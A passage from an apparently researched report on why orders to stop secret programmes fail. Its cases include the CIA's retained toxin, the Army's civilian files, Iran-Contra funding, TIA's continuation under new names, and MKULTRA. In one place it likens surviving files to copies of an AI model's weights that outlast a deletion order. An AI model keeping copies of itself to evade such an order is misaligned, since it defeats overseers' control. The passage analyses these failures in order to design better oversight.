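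Colby called the episode a wrong decision by a middle-grade officer, and Helms called it an aberration. Gordon had retired in 1972, but at least one of the people involved still worked for the agency in September 1975. Colby said he had not yet disciplined anyone but was considering it. The hearings record no penalty for those who kept the toxin or for the senior officials who failed to check.

By then Colby could not simply carry out the original order. He said he wanted to destroy the toxin but had to keep it as possible evidence, and medical researchers had asked him to save it for them.

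### Files that had already been copied

Investigators could at least compare the toxin's weight with the amounts recorded in 1970. What a laboratory made, minus what it used, gave away and destroyed, should equal what it still has. The comparison revealed a 3-gram discrepancy that nobody could explain. The same check does not work for information, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

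The US Army ran into this difficulty with its files on civilians. After the urban riots of 1967, it expanded its monitoring of political protest on the grounds that troops might have to restore order. Agents sent their reports to Army intelligence headquarters at Fort Holabird, Maryland, which stored them in a computer and distributed them to major Army posts around the country. Senate investigators later estimated that Army intelligence had files on about 100,000 people.

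Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. Within weeks the Army told Congress that it was getting rid of the Fort Holabird data bank. The first order dealt with the collection that critics knew about, but Pyle reported that July that others remained, including a microfilm archive kept by the Army's counter-intelligence analysts.

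On 1 March 1971, while a Senate subcommittee under Sam Ervin was holding hearings on the files, the Pentagon issued a wider directive. It restricted the collection of information about people unconnected with the department and gave officials 90 days to destroy information that the rules did not allow them to keep. Ervin's staff nevertheless obtained printouts from the Army's data banks and published an analysis of them in 1972. Copies had therefore survived the first destruction order, and Congress needed them to find out what the Army had been doing.

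The Army had also shared reports with the FBI, the Justice Department and local police forces, and the Pentagon's directive could not make them search their files. Someone could have asked them to, but only with a list of which reports had gone where, and such a list soon becomes incomplete as offices pass reports on. The Army could show that it had wiped a particular computer or burned a particular set of cards, but not that nobody still had the information.

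A surviving copy of a programme's files also undermines a stop order more than a surviving gram of toxin. The toxin was valuable because it was hard to make, with *Time* giving the yield as 1 gram from 100 pounds of shellfish. One misplaced bottle would not be enough to rebuild the stockpile, but a single reel of microfilm can replace every set of files the Army destroyed. The same applies to the technical documents South Africa kept from a weapons programme it had ended, and to any copy of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that survives an order to delete them.

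Destroying every copy can be a way to escape scrutiny. Helms confirmed that the CIA had destroyed records of a separate drug-testing programme in about January 1973, shortly before he left office. Senators investigating that programme two years later had far less to work with. An order to destroy files therefore also has to preserve evidence, for example by requiring one set to be sealed where only investigators can reach it.

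### A ban that the army forgot

A standing prohibition works only while people remember it. In August 1971 interrogators in Northern Ireland used five techniques on a group of detainees: hooding, forced standing against a wall, continuous noise, sleep deprivation, and deprivation of food and drink. On 2 March 1972 the prime minister, Edward Heath, told the House of Commons that interrogators would not use them again. He added that a later government that wanted to use them would probably have to ask Parliament for the power.

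On 14 September 2003 British soldiers in Basra detained Baha Mousa, a 26-year-old hotel receptionist, with several other Iraqi men. They hooded the prisoners, forced them into stress positions, kept them awake and beat them. Mousa died the next day with 93 injuries. A public inquiry chaired by Sir William Gage, a retired judge, reported in September 2011 on how soldiers had come to use methods banned since 1972.

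Gage found that the Ministry of Defence had largely lost its knowledge of the ban, and called this a corporate failure. In 1972 the government had put Heath's promise into a written directive, but it applied to internal security operations, such as the army's work in Northern Ireland at the time. Nobody properly added the ban to the rules for prisoners taken in a war. The prisoner-of-war manual in use in 2003 did not mention the five techniques, and interrogators' training did not make the prohibition clear.

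The wording left another gap. Heath had banned the techniques as aids to interrogation, but soldiers also hooded prisoners for security, to stop them seeing a base or recognising each other. A guard could hood a prisoner for security and leave the hood on until questioning, and nobody watching could tell when the permitted use had ended.

In spring 2003, before Mousa's arrest, the British divisional commander in Iraq orally ordered his troops to stop hooding prisoners, after an army lawyer and the Red Cross objected. The inquiry found that the order did not reach everyone, and that later written instructions did not make the units that replaced his fully aware of it. Two stop orders now covered hooding, one of them only a few months old, but the battalion holding Mousa still treated hooding and stress positions as routine.

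The army's failure to remember the 1972 ban explains only part of the abuse. Soldiers did not need a directive to know that they must not beat a bound prisoner, and Gage did not accept ignorance of the ban as an excuse for the violence. The failure matters more for the hooding and stress positions, which several soldiers believed their superiors had approved. Anyone uneasy about these practices would have had a much stronger objection if the army had kept the prohibition in its manuals. One corporal admitted inhuman treatment and received a year in prison, and a court martial cleared the other defendants.

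### What a complete order would contain

The failures in the three cases suggest that a stop order should include the following items. No single statute or manual lists them all.

| Part of the order | What it should contain | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every code name, product and location, and every outside holder | Gordon classed the toxin as a chemical; the 1972 directive covered only some operations |
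| Exceptions | The permitted purpose, quantity and holder | "Defensive research" and "security" could each justify carrying on |
| Recipients | A named person at each level, who signs for a written copy | Nobody could prove what Gottlieb told Gordon |
| Freeze | No transfers or copying from the moment of issue | The toxin moved while the Army was preparing to destroy its stocks |
| Inventory | Separate counts by the owner and the custodian, checked against production and distribution records | Neither the Army nor the CIA counted the 11 grams |
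| Disposal | Method, deadline, outside witness and signed certificate; for files, confirmation from other recipients and a sealed set for investigators | Helms relied on an oral report, and Army files remained in other collections |
| Questions | One official who rules on doubtful cases, with the activity stopped in the meantime | Gordon's small staff decided for themselves |
| Upkeep | An office that keeps a continuing ban in manuals, training and handover notes | The British army lost track of its own prohibition |

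The freeze and the rule on doubtful cases would probably have made the most difference to what happened to the toxin. Gordon did not hide his reasoning from the colleagues he consulted, and he might well have asked a designated official if there had been one. If the official had refused or taken a month to reply, the toxin would have stayed at Fort Detrick with the rest of the material awaiting destruction.

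Helms's objection to paperwork still applies, because each recipient and each certificate adds to the number of people who know. The Pentagon's practice in 1970 suggests a way to limit this. A few officials can keep the full order while each holder receives only the part that concerns him, in language exact enough to follow. It is harder to limit what outside witnesses learn, because a witness has to see the material to confirm that it has been destroyed.

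A signed certificate would have required Gottlieb to state how many grams of toxin the Army had destroyed, and somebody would have had to open the storeroom to get that figure. It would not have stopped an officer determined to keep the toxin. Gottlieb had already assured his superiors that the job was done, and he could have put the same assurance in writing.

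## Cutting off the money

Most secret programmes need new money every year for staff, contractors and equipment, so Congress can try to stop one with a funding bar, a law that forbids spending money on a named programme or purpose. A president can veto such a law, but Congress usually puts it inside a large spending bill that the rest of the government needs. A budget cut would not have made anyone destroy the CIA's 11 grams of toxin, because keeping it in a freezer cost almost nothing.

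### How Congress pays for secrets

Congress normally funds a programme through two laws. An authorisation approves the activity and caps its cost, and an appropriation provides the money. Most intelligence figures are secret, so the public text refers to a secret document and gives it legal force. For fiscal 1994, which ended on 30 September 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee's text authorised the amounts and staff limits listed in a classified schedule prepared alongside the bill.

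Congress can also set conditions in a classified annex, the secret part of a budget law or committee report, and so end a programme without revealing that it exists. The annex binds an agency only where the public law adopts it. The rest is a committee's request, but agencies usually comply because the same committee will consider their next budget. An annex can also continue work that Congress has publicly defunded, as happened with parts of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project.

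### When intelligence money may move

A section of the U.S. Code dating from December 1985 allows an agency to spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has "specifically authorized" it. Normally the agency must have named the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, and Congress must have both authorised and appropriated the money. A statement in the Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993) explains that only a statute can give this authorisation. Telling the committees and getting their agreement is not enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress makes binding decisions by passing laws. By the same logic, a committee's objection does not bar funding.

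The law has exceptions. The CIA can draw on a contingency reserve after notifying the intelligence and appropriations committees. An agency can also move money from one authorised activity to another of higher priority, again with notice. Until 2010 it had to show that the need was unforeseen, but making a programme more effective or efficient is now reason enough. Agencies also keep their general power to buy goods and services from one another.

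None of these exceptions lets an agency fund an activity for which Congress has denied money. But an agency can dispute whether Congress denied the money or merely did not provide it, and whether a new project with a similar aim counts as the same activity.

Intelligence spending does not always need both an appropriation and a separate authorisation act. Annual defence appropriations acts usually contain a clause that treats their intelligence money as specifically authorised until that year's intelligence authorisation act becomes law. No such act became law for fiscal 2006 to 2009, so an appropriation could be enough on its own in those years.

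### A crime without prosecutions

An official who spends money despite a funding bar may also violate the Antideficiency Act. *Antideficiency Act Background*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains that officials may not commit the government to a payment unless the available appropriation can cover it. The Act arguably applies to a funding bar because the amount available for a forbidden purpose is zero.

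A violation of the Antideficiency Act can lead to suspension or dismissal. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The head of the agency must report any violation to the president and Congress and send a copy to GAO. The American Action Forum's *Antideficiency Act Primer*, citing GAO, says that no federal employee appears ever to have been prosecuted or convicted under the Act. It counted only eight employees suspended or removed since 2005, but argued that the threat of prosecution still makes officials careful.

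Agencies sent GAO nine violation reports in fiscal 2025, none of them from an intelligence agency. That is weak evidence that intelligence agencies comply, because an agency can report only the violations it discovers.

The Act is weakest when the president wants the money spent. During the government shutdown of October 2025, President Trump had the Pentagon pay troops from other accounts. According to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025), the administration argued that the money had a reasonable connection to military pay and came from multi-year funds that were still available. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute violations, and it answers to the president, so an official who follows a presidential order faces a greater risk of prosecution under the next administration than under the current one.

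### The Boland amendments

The main test of a funding bar on a covert programme came in the 1980s. By the end of 1981 the Reagan administration was secretly supporting the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the two congressional committees that investigated the affair, describes how Congress first restricted the CIA's spending through a classified annex that took effect in September 1982. That December, after newspapers had described the secret war, Congress put a similar restriction in a public law. Edward Boland, chair of the House intelligence committee, sponsored the restriction, and the House passed it by 411 votes to 0.

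Boland and the administration soon disagreed about what the law prohibited. It forbade aid "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". Boland said this ruled out helping any group that had that purpose, as the Contras plainly did. The administration said only the American government's purpose counted, and pointed out that the House had rejected a version that based the ban on the recipients' known intentions.

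In December 1983 Congress capped the year's spending on the Contras at $24 million from any source. Boland had wanted to end the aid, but he accepted the cap because, without a new law, the CIA could have spent much more from temporary funding and its contingency reserve. The money ran out around June 1984. By then the press had revealed the CIA's part in mining Nicaragua's harbours, and congressional support for the programme had collapsed. The amendment of October 1984 closed most of the gaps in the first one.

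| | December 1982 | October 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Money covered | Funds provided in that act | All funds available to the agencies during fiscal 1985 |
| Agencies | CIA and Pentagon | CIA, Pentagon and any other body "involved in intelligence activities" |
| Test | Purpose of the aid | Purpose or effect of the spending |
| Kind of support | Equipment, training, advice or other support for military activities | Direct or indirect support for military or paramilitary operations |

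Boland told the House that the new wording also covered salaries and overheads. The CIA had reportedly charged a $1.2 million ship used in the mining to its general operating budget to keep the cost outside the cap.

The 1984 Boland Amendment allowed the president to ask for renewed aid to the Contras after February 1985. When he did, the Senate voted in favour and the House against. Congress approved $27 million in humanitarian aid that August, then allowed the CIA to provide communications equipment and intelligence, and in October 1986 approved $100 million in mostly military aid. *Boland Amendment Provisions*, a White House summary (Yanagida, 1987), lists five versions of the restrictions in four years. One version set out permitted spending, eventually $13 million, in a classified annex. Officials who hoped that Congress would renew aid had a reason to keep the Contras fighting until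 it did.

### An agency that was not on the list

President Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul", as Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, put it. The work went to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on that staff, ran the operation under McFarlane and then his successor, John Poindexter.

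The 1984 amendment did not name the NSC. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and seven other Republicans on the investigating committees argued that its staff were therefore free to help. Their *Minority Report* traced the amendment's phrase "involved in intelligence activities" to a 1980 oversight law from which, they said, Congress had deliberately left out the NSC. The majority replied that the words were an ordinary description, which would not cover an NSC staff that only coordinated policy but did cover one that ran a secret war.

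The evidence from the time supports the majority. McFarlane testified that he believed the amendment covered his staff, and he had assured Congress that they were obeying it. Nobody asked the Justice Department for an opinion. The only legal opinion at the time in favour of an exemption came from the counsel to a White House oversight board, who had never practised law before taking that job. He assumed that the NSC staff ran no operations, which he later admitted was wrong. Poindexter kept the opinion quiet because he feared that Congress would respond by naming the NSC in the law.

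The Pentagon paid North's salary, and even that opinion included a warning that such an arrangement might bring him under the amendment, because the amendment named the Pentagon.

### Paying for a war without Congress

Between June 1984 and early 1986, Reagan, his national security advisers and the NSC staff secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries, according to the congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). Private donors gave another $2.7 million in 1985 and 1986. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel appointed to prosecute the affair, established that Saudi Arabia alone gave $32 million.

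At first the donors paid into accounts that the Contras controlled. In July 1985 North took over the money and had donations sent to Swiss accounts run by Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner Albert Hakim. Their network of companies, which they called the Enterprise, bought aircraft, hired pilots and had its own airstrip in Costa Rica.

The Enterprise also handled secret sales of American missiles to Iran, which the administration hoped would free hostages in Lebanon. *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of Walsh's final report, states that the Enterprise received $30.3 million from these sales in 1986, including payment for replacement missiles for Israel. It returned $12.2 million to the government and spent about $2.1 million on direct expenses. That left about $16 million, which Walsh concluded belonged to the United States. Cheney and colleagues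 put the amount diverted to the Contras at about $3.8 million, or roughly a quarter of the surplus.

Nobody outside the operation audited the partners who held the rest of the money. They paid $3.1 million for one shipload of arms meant for the Contras. They later sold it through intermediaries to the CIA, which did not know who owned it, and received $1.2 million. Despite the loss, they divided more than $861,000 among themselves as profit.

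The foreign and private gifts came to $36.7 million, more than the $24 million Congress had allowed for fiscal 1984. A few donors could therefore replace the whole congressional budget for a small guerrilla war. They would find it much harder to pay for, say, a satellite programme or a large AI training run, so a funding bar is a stronger stop order against expensive programmes.

### Exposure and punishment

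In the summer of 1985, the press reported that the NSC staff were raising money for the Contras and giving them military help. When congressional committees asked about this, McFarlane assured them that his staff were complying with the letter and spirit of the law. In 1986 North told the House intelligence committee that he was neither raising money for the Contras nor giving them military advice. He later admitted that statements he had helped make to Congress were false.

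The operation was first exposed by chance on 5 October 1986, when Nicaraguan forces shot down one of Secord's supply planes and captured an American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. He said he had been delivering arms for the CIA, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022). On 3 November a Lebanese magazine reported the missile sales to Iran. On 22 November a Justice Department official found a memorandum about the diverted profits that North had failed to shred. Congress's budget controls played no part in the discovery because the money had never been in the budget.

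Walsh charged 14 people, but he could not charge anyone just for breaching the Boland amendment. The amendment set no penalty, and *Iran-Contra Affair* calls it a "noncriminal statute". His broadest charge was that North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim had conspired to defraud the United States by running the secret operation. He dropped the main conspiracy count against North in January 1989 because the administration would not release classified information needed for the trial. A government can therefore block the prosecution of its own officials by refusing to declassify the evidence.

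Most of the convictions were for lying, hiding information or financial offences. Juries convicted North in 1989 of offences that included obstructing Congress and destroying documents, and Poindexter in 1990 of conspiracy, obstruction and false statements. Both men had testified to Congress under a promise that prosecutors would not use what they said. Their testimony helped Congress learn what happened, but appeals courts overturned their convictions, the two most important, because it might have influenced witnesses.

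McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. Secord and Hakim also pleaded guilty, as the Independent Counsel recorded. Only Thomas Clines, a former CIA officer who shared in the profits, went to prison, for tax offences. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, among them McFarlane and Caspar Weinberger, the former defence secretary, who had not yet stood trial.

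### Can Congress forbid it?

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The majority of the congressional Iran-Contra committees argued that this rule would mean little if officials could raise the money elsewhere. If Congress refuses to pay for a policy, the president must persuade it to change its mind. The majority added that foreign donors may expect something in return, citing Secord's remark that "where there is a quid, there is a quo."

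The minority began from the president's power to conduct diplomacy. It argued that a president may ask another government to pay for something both countries want, and may encourage citizens to support a lawful cause. It reasoned that because Congress could not forbid this directly, it could not forbid it by attaching a condition to an appropriation. Yanagida's White House summary similarly said that the law restricted spending by defence and intelligence agencies and left the president free to discuss contributions with foreign leaders.

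The two reports agree more than their tone suggests. Cheney and colleagues accepted that Congress could forbid the entire government to spend any money, including salaries, on covert or overt military support for the Contras. They cited a 1976 law that had imposed such a ban on American support to rebels in Angola. In their view, Congress had not written a ban that broad in 1984. They also found nothing to justify Poindexter's decision to divert the arms profits.

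Much of the remaining disagreement depends on who controls money from outside. When Saudi Arabia paid the Contras directly, the minority could plausibly call it one government helping a cause that another supported. From July 1985 an American official directed the money, the aircraft and the deliveries, which made the operation hard to distinguish from a government programme with a private bank account. The case for treating the missile profits as public money is even stronger, because the Pentagon had bought the missiles with appropriated funds.

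The minority also complained that the president had no fair chance to veto the amendment, which took up a few paragraphs in a spending bill of about 1,200 pages. The bill came weeks before a national election, and a veto would have shut down the government. The minority still thought Reagan should have vetoed it, and called the decision to deceive Congress self-defeating. The majority answered that a law passed as a compromise is still a law. The Supreme Court never ruled on the dispute.

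In 1991 Congress closed part of the gap. The ban on paying for a covert action without a finding now applies to every department and entity of the government, and it covers money "otherwise available" to them as well as appropriations. But the separate ban on activities for which Congress has denied money still applies only to an "intelligence agency". The U.S. Code defines an intelligence agency as any government entity involved in intelligence activities, which is almost the same wording that was disputed in the 1980s.

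### Money left over from earlier years

A cut in next year's budget has little immediate effect on an agency that still has last year's money. The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates American spy satellites, and the government did not admit that it existed until 1992. In September 1995 the press reported that it had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds. John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, removed its two most senior officials in February 1996, and by May the estimate of unspent funds had reached about $4 billion. Press reports put the office's annual spending at roughly $6 billion, so it could have run for about eight months without new money.

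The public accounts describe poor financial control and cautious budgeting, but do not show that the office used the balances to continue a forbidden programme. Even so, a committee that cut a satellite from the coming budget would have had little reason to suspect that work could continue on unspent money from earlier years. The 1982 Boland amendment would not have covered such balances because it applied only to funds provided in that year's act. A reliable ban has to cover all available funds, as the 1984 version did, or cancel the old balance as well as barring new funds.

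### A satellite with friends on other committees

In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported on a secret satellite programme called Misty, designed to make spacecraft hard for other countries to detect. Its expected cost had reportedly almost doubled, from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted two years in a row to end it, but the House intelligence committee and both appropriations committees continued to support it. Four Democrats on the Senate committee, including Jay Rockefeller, refused to sign the compromise text of that year's intelligence authorisation.

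Rockefeller criticised the Misty programme on the Senate floor as wasteful, but he could not name it or describe what it did. Its opponents had to persuade the few colleagues cleared to know about it, some of whom sat on the committees funding it.

Officials who kept working on Misty were not disobeying Congress, because the Senate committee could propose a funding bar but could not enact one on its own. The committee voted twice to end the programme and failed, but press reports in 2007 said that Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had cancelled it.

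### Barring money for programmes nobody has reported

Congress has also tried to cut off money for programmes it could not name. In June 2023 David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, publicly alleged that secret programmes were recovering and studying craft of non-human origin without telling Congress. That month the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a draft intelligence authorisation for fiscal 2024 with a clause on "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the official term for UFOs. The clause would have barred the use of money provided by any act of Congress for restricted programmes on the subject unless officials had specifically described and justified those programmes to Congress.

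The narrower version that became law in December 2023 applied to money in the intelligence part of that year's defence act. It allowed spending once the director of national intelligence had given details of the activity to the responsible committees and congressional leaders. In March 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates such sightings reported that it had found no evidence for the alleged recovery programmes, so there may have been no spending for the clause to stop.

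The technique is still worth considering apart from this subject. An intelligence activity that no budget request has identified is probably unlawful already, because Congress has not specifically authorised it. But an agency could describe a project as "advanced materials research" and claim that this was enough. A clause that requires details of the particular activity makes that harder, and works even if Congress does not know the activity's code name.

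Such a clause also gives a finance officer or contractor a specific reason to ask whether the committees have been told. The question is useful only if that person knows what the programme really does.

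## Programmes that continued under another name or agency

Officials who write stop orders usually name an office, a programme or a budget line, because these are easy to identify. Another office with its own budget can then take over the people, contracts, software and purpose, so the work continues after the named programme has ended as ordered. The best-documented American example is Total Information Awareness (TIA), the Pentagon data-mining project that Congress closed in 2003.

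### What Total Information Awareness included

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, opened an Information Awareness Office. John Poindexter, a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, headed it. He thought that terrorists preparing an attack would leave traces in ordinary records. Under his plan, as described in Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed*, analysts would study past attacks, imagine future ones and list the actions that attackers would probably take, such as taking flying lessons soon after arriving from the Middle East. Software would then search travel, credit card, housing and medical databases for people who fitted the pattern.

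Innocent people would also fit the pattern. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reports that one of the project's researchers acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result".

It was never clear how much of the office's work counted as TIA. A senior Pentagon official put TIA's budget at $10 million for fiscal 2003, but that paid only for joining separate tools into a prototype. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* lists 16 projects in Poindexter's office, with a combined budget request of $137.5 million that year. DARPA had linked eight of them, worth $110.6 million, to the prototype. A ban on TIA could therefore cover 7, 80 or 100 per cent of the office's spending, depending on the definition, and DARPA's director used the widest definition.

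Other agencies were using the tools before Congress acted. Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) describes a classified network on which they tested TIA software with real intelligence data. By August 2003 the network had 320 users, including staff of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Investigators at Guantanamo Bay used the tools to look for connections between detainees. Secrecy News (2003), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the Pentagon's inspector general later criticised DARPA for not assessing the technology's effects on privacy as it moved into operational use.

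### The ban and its exception

Poindexter first planned to classify TIA, but DARPA ran it openly to attract new ideas. This allowed journalists and privacy groups to examine it, and hostile coverage began in late 2002. In July 2003 two senators revealed that the DARPA office running TIA was also planning a market in which people could bet on future terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned the following month.

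The House and Senate had meanwhile drafted different restrictions. The House text, which beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment* reproduces in part, restricted deployment and transfers to other agencies but not research. The Senate's definition, in the Congressional Record (2003), covered "any related information awareness program" but only within the Department of Defense.

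The final version was section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for fiscal 2004, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It barred the use of funds from any act of Congress for TIA, for "any successor program" in any part of the federal government, or for the individual components that DARPA had developed. Read alone, those words would have stopped another agency from taking over the research.

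In the accompanying explanation, House and Senate negotiators directed the Pentagon to close Poindexter's office immediately. They allowed four areas of its research to continue at DARPA and said these were not part of TIA. But DARPA's budget papers had listed at least one of them, Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment, as a project that would supply technology for the TIA system.

Section 8131 exempted from its ban a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which was described in the classified annex and funded from the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence activities wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

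President George W. Bush signed the act on 30 September 2003. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2003), he argued that the annex accompanied the act but was not part of it, and said the executive branch would treat the reference to it as "advisory in effect". On that view, the only binding description of the permitted programme was the short public phrase about tools, which would fit much of what TIA had been building. Bush's objection did not affect the limits on deployment, because they were in the public text.

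### Basketball and Topsail

Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) established that two of the main projects had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which sponsored research for all the intelligence agencies from offices at NSA headquarters. ARDA employed only eight technologists, according to Sniffen, and outside companies and universities did the research. It could therefore take over a project by paying the same contractors.

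Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build the TIA prototype. After the ban, its executive Brian Sharkey told subcontractors by email that a new sponsor would let them "continue much of our previous work" under the name Basketball. Another employee reminded the staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

A public Pentagon document for fiscal 2004 described Basketball in the same words that earlier contract papers had used for the TIA prototype. Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks, became Topsail, and Harris found a similar match between their descriptions. SAIC, which owned Hicks & Associates, won a $3.7 million Topsail contract in October 2005.

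ARDA also took over the experimental network, renamed it the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration, and kept its schedule of experiments, each named after a wind. By December 2004 the NSA had at least 15 connections to the network. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told Sniffen that some of the office's 18 projects on extracting evidence and discovering links, among its most contentious research, had also continued.

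Some contractors did lose money. The president of Cycorp, a Texas software company, told Sniffen that closing Poindexter's office had left a seven-figure shortfall in its budget. In February 2006 a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts said the project was being cancelled for lack of funds.

### Evasion, or permission given in secret

The emails, the new names and a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in February 2006 all suggest that officials and contractors were hiding the work from Congress. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* transcribes part of the hearing. Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the campaign against TIA, asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the FBI director said they did not know. General Michael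 Hayden, who had run the NSA when the projects moved, asked to answer in closed session. Wyden may already have known the answer and wanted it on the public record.

The evidence that Congress permitted the transfers is stronger. *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, acknowledged that foreign intelligence agencies could still use tools developed under TIA. *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (Secrecy News, 2003) quotes Senator Daniel Inouye as saying the next day that the negotiators had agreed to let classified data-mining work continue. A Senate aide confirmed to reporters that money and programmes had moved, but would not say which or where.

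*The Total Information Awareness Project Lives On* (Williams, 2006) cites people who had seen the annex and said it preserved funding for TIA's components if other agencies took them over. If they are right, ARDA was using an exception that Congress had written for this purpose, and the ban on successors did not apply. The names probably changed partly because the work was now classified and TIA had become a political liability, and neither reason proves disobedience.

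The Senate approved the bill 95 to 0, and Wyden announced that "the lights are out", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Senators who read only the public text could see that there was an exception, but not that it would save the core of the system. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Sniffen that "the whole congressional action looks like a shell game". His criticism of Congress seems fairer than accusing the NSA of defying a vote.

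Nobody has shown publicly whether the agencies obeyed the limits on deployment. Since 2001 the NSA had been intercepting, without warrants, some calls and emails to and from people in the United States. Williams found no proof that the NSA used TIA tools for this. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, thought such tools would plausibly help but did not know whether the NSA was using them. A former official told Government Executive that early TIA software crashed under the load when NSA researchers tried it on their own data. The agency is therefore unlikely to have depended on the software at first, but the crash is weak evidence about later versions.

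### The privacy research that ended

ARDA dropped the parts of TIA designed to protect the public. It ended a multimillion-dollar effort on privacy technology and abandoned work on audit trails, which would have kept a permanent record of any abuse by users.

*Total Information Awareness* (Harsha, 2006) describes one of the lost projects, at the Palo Alto Research Center in California. The researchers planned a "privacy appliance" that the owner of a commercial database would place between its records and government analysts. It would block queries that could identify someone, including queries that seem harmless separately but could identify someone when combined. It would also control who had access and keep a log that nobody could alter.

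Peter Harsha handled government affairs for the Computing Research Association, which represented computer scientists. He had supported the research but opposed any deployment until researchers had solved the privacy problems. He argued that the ban had driven the research underground and made it impossible for outsiders to question its safeguards. Jim Harper, a privacy campaigner, disagreed. He wanted to stop such programmes while they were small because he thought they became too hard to stop once they grew.

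Harper's argument is good if the ban ends the work. In this case, much of the research continued where Harper could no longer see it, and the ban stopped the research he would have minded least. Campaigners did gain limits on domestic use, which Congress put into law, but those limits were harder to check without the audit trails.

### MKULTRA and MKSEARCH

The CIA's MKULTRA programme studied ways of controlling human behaviour, mainly with drugs. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, approved it in April 1953. Its head was Sidney Gottlieb, who later received the order to dispose of the CIA's shellfish toxin. Under MKULTRA, CIA officers and a federal narcotics agent gave LSD to people without telling them. In November 1953 Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days after Gottlieb's team had put LSD in his drink.

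The tests on unwitting people continued for another decade. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general, John Earman, reviewed MKULTRA and recommended ending the tests. He also found that its managers kept no records of how they planned and approved them. The agency suspended the tests, but Richard Helms, then head of covert operations, argued for resuming them. He complained in 1964 that the agency was losing its ability to use drugs in operations because it could not test them realistically.

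The CIA continued the rest of its MKULTRA research under the name MKSEARCH, which it funded from fiscal 1966 to 1972. The stated purpose was still to develop covert ways of changing human behaviour with chemical, biological and radioactive materials.

Renaming MKULTRA as MKSEARCH did not in itself breach the stop order, which suspended testing on people who had not consented, whatever the programme was called. MKSEARCH would have breached the order only if officers had resumed that testing. No surviving record shows that they did, but the record is poor because Helms had the MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973. The CIA also kept the apartments where it had run many of the tests, in San Francisco until 1965 and in New York until 1966.

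In 1977 a search prompted by a freedom of information request found seven boxes of MKULTRA papers, mostly financial. They had survived because the branch's budget staff had stored them separately. The papers covered 149 subprojects and allowed investigators to trace payments to universities, hospitals, prisons and drug companies, but they contained little about what had happened to the people tested. Payment records and contract descriptions help investigators follow a renamed programme because copies usually exist outside its own files. Harris identified Basketball and Topsail from the same kind of paperwork.

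### The end of the bulk email programme

An agency can also end a programme but continue to obtain its data under a different law. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting metadata from Americans' emails in bulk. The metadata showed who wrote to whom and when, but not the contents. From July 2004 the NSA collected them under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that authorises surveillance. The agency ended the programme in December 2011 and destroyed the records it had collected.

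The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A government spokesman then said officials had ended it for operational and resource reasons and had not restarted it. Wyden and another senator, Mark Udall, gave a different explanation. They said they had pressed intelligence officials in 2011 for evidence that the programme worked, and the officials could not produce any.

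In November 2015 the *New York Times* reported on a document by the NSA's inspector general that the newspaper had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document gave four reasons for ending the programme. The government had blacked out three, but the fourth was that other legal authorities could meet some of the same intelligence needs.

The NSA can collect communications abroad under presidential rules, without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. These can include emails between two Americans, which may cross a foreign cable or sit on a foreign server. By early 2011 the agency had allowed its analysts to use Americans' metadata from such collection to trace chains of contacts. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the NSA obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages to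 Americans.

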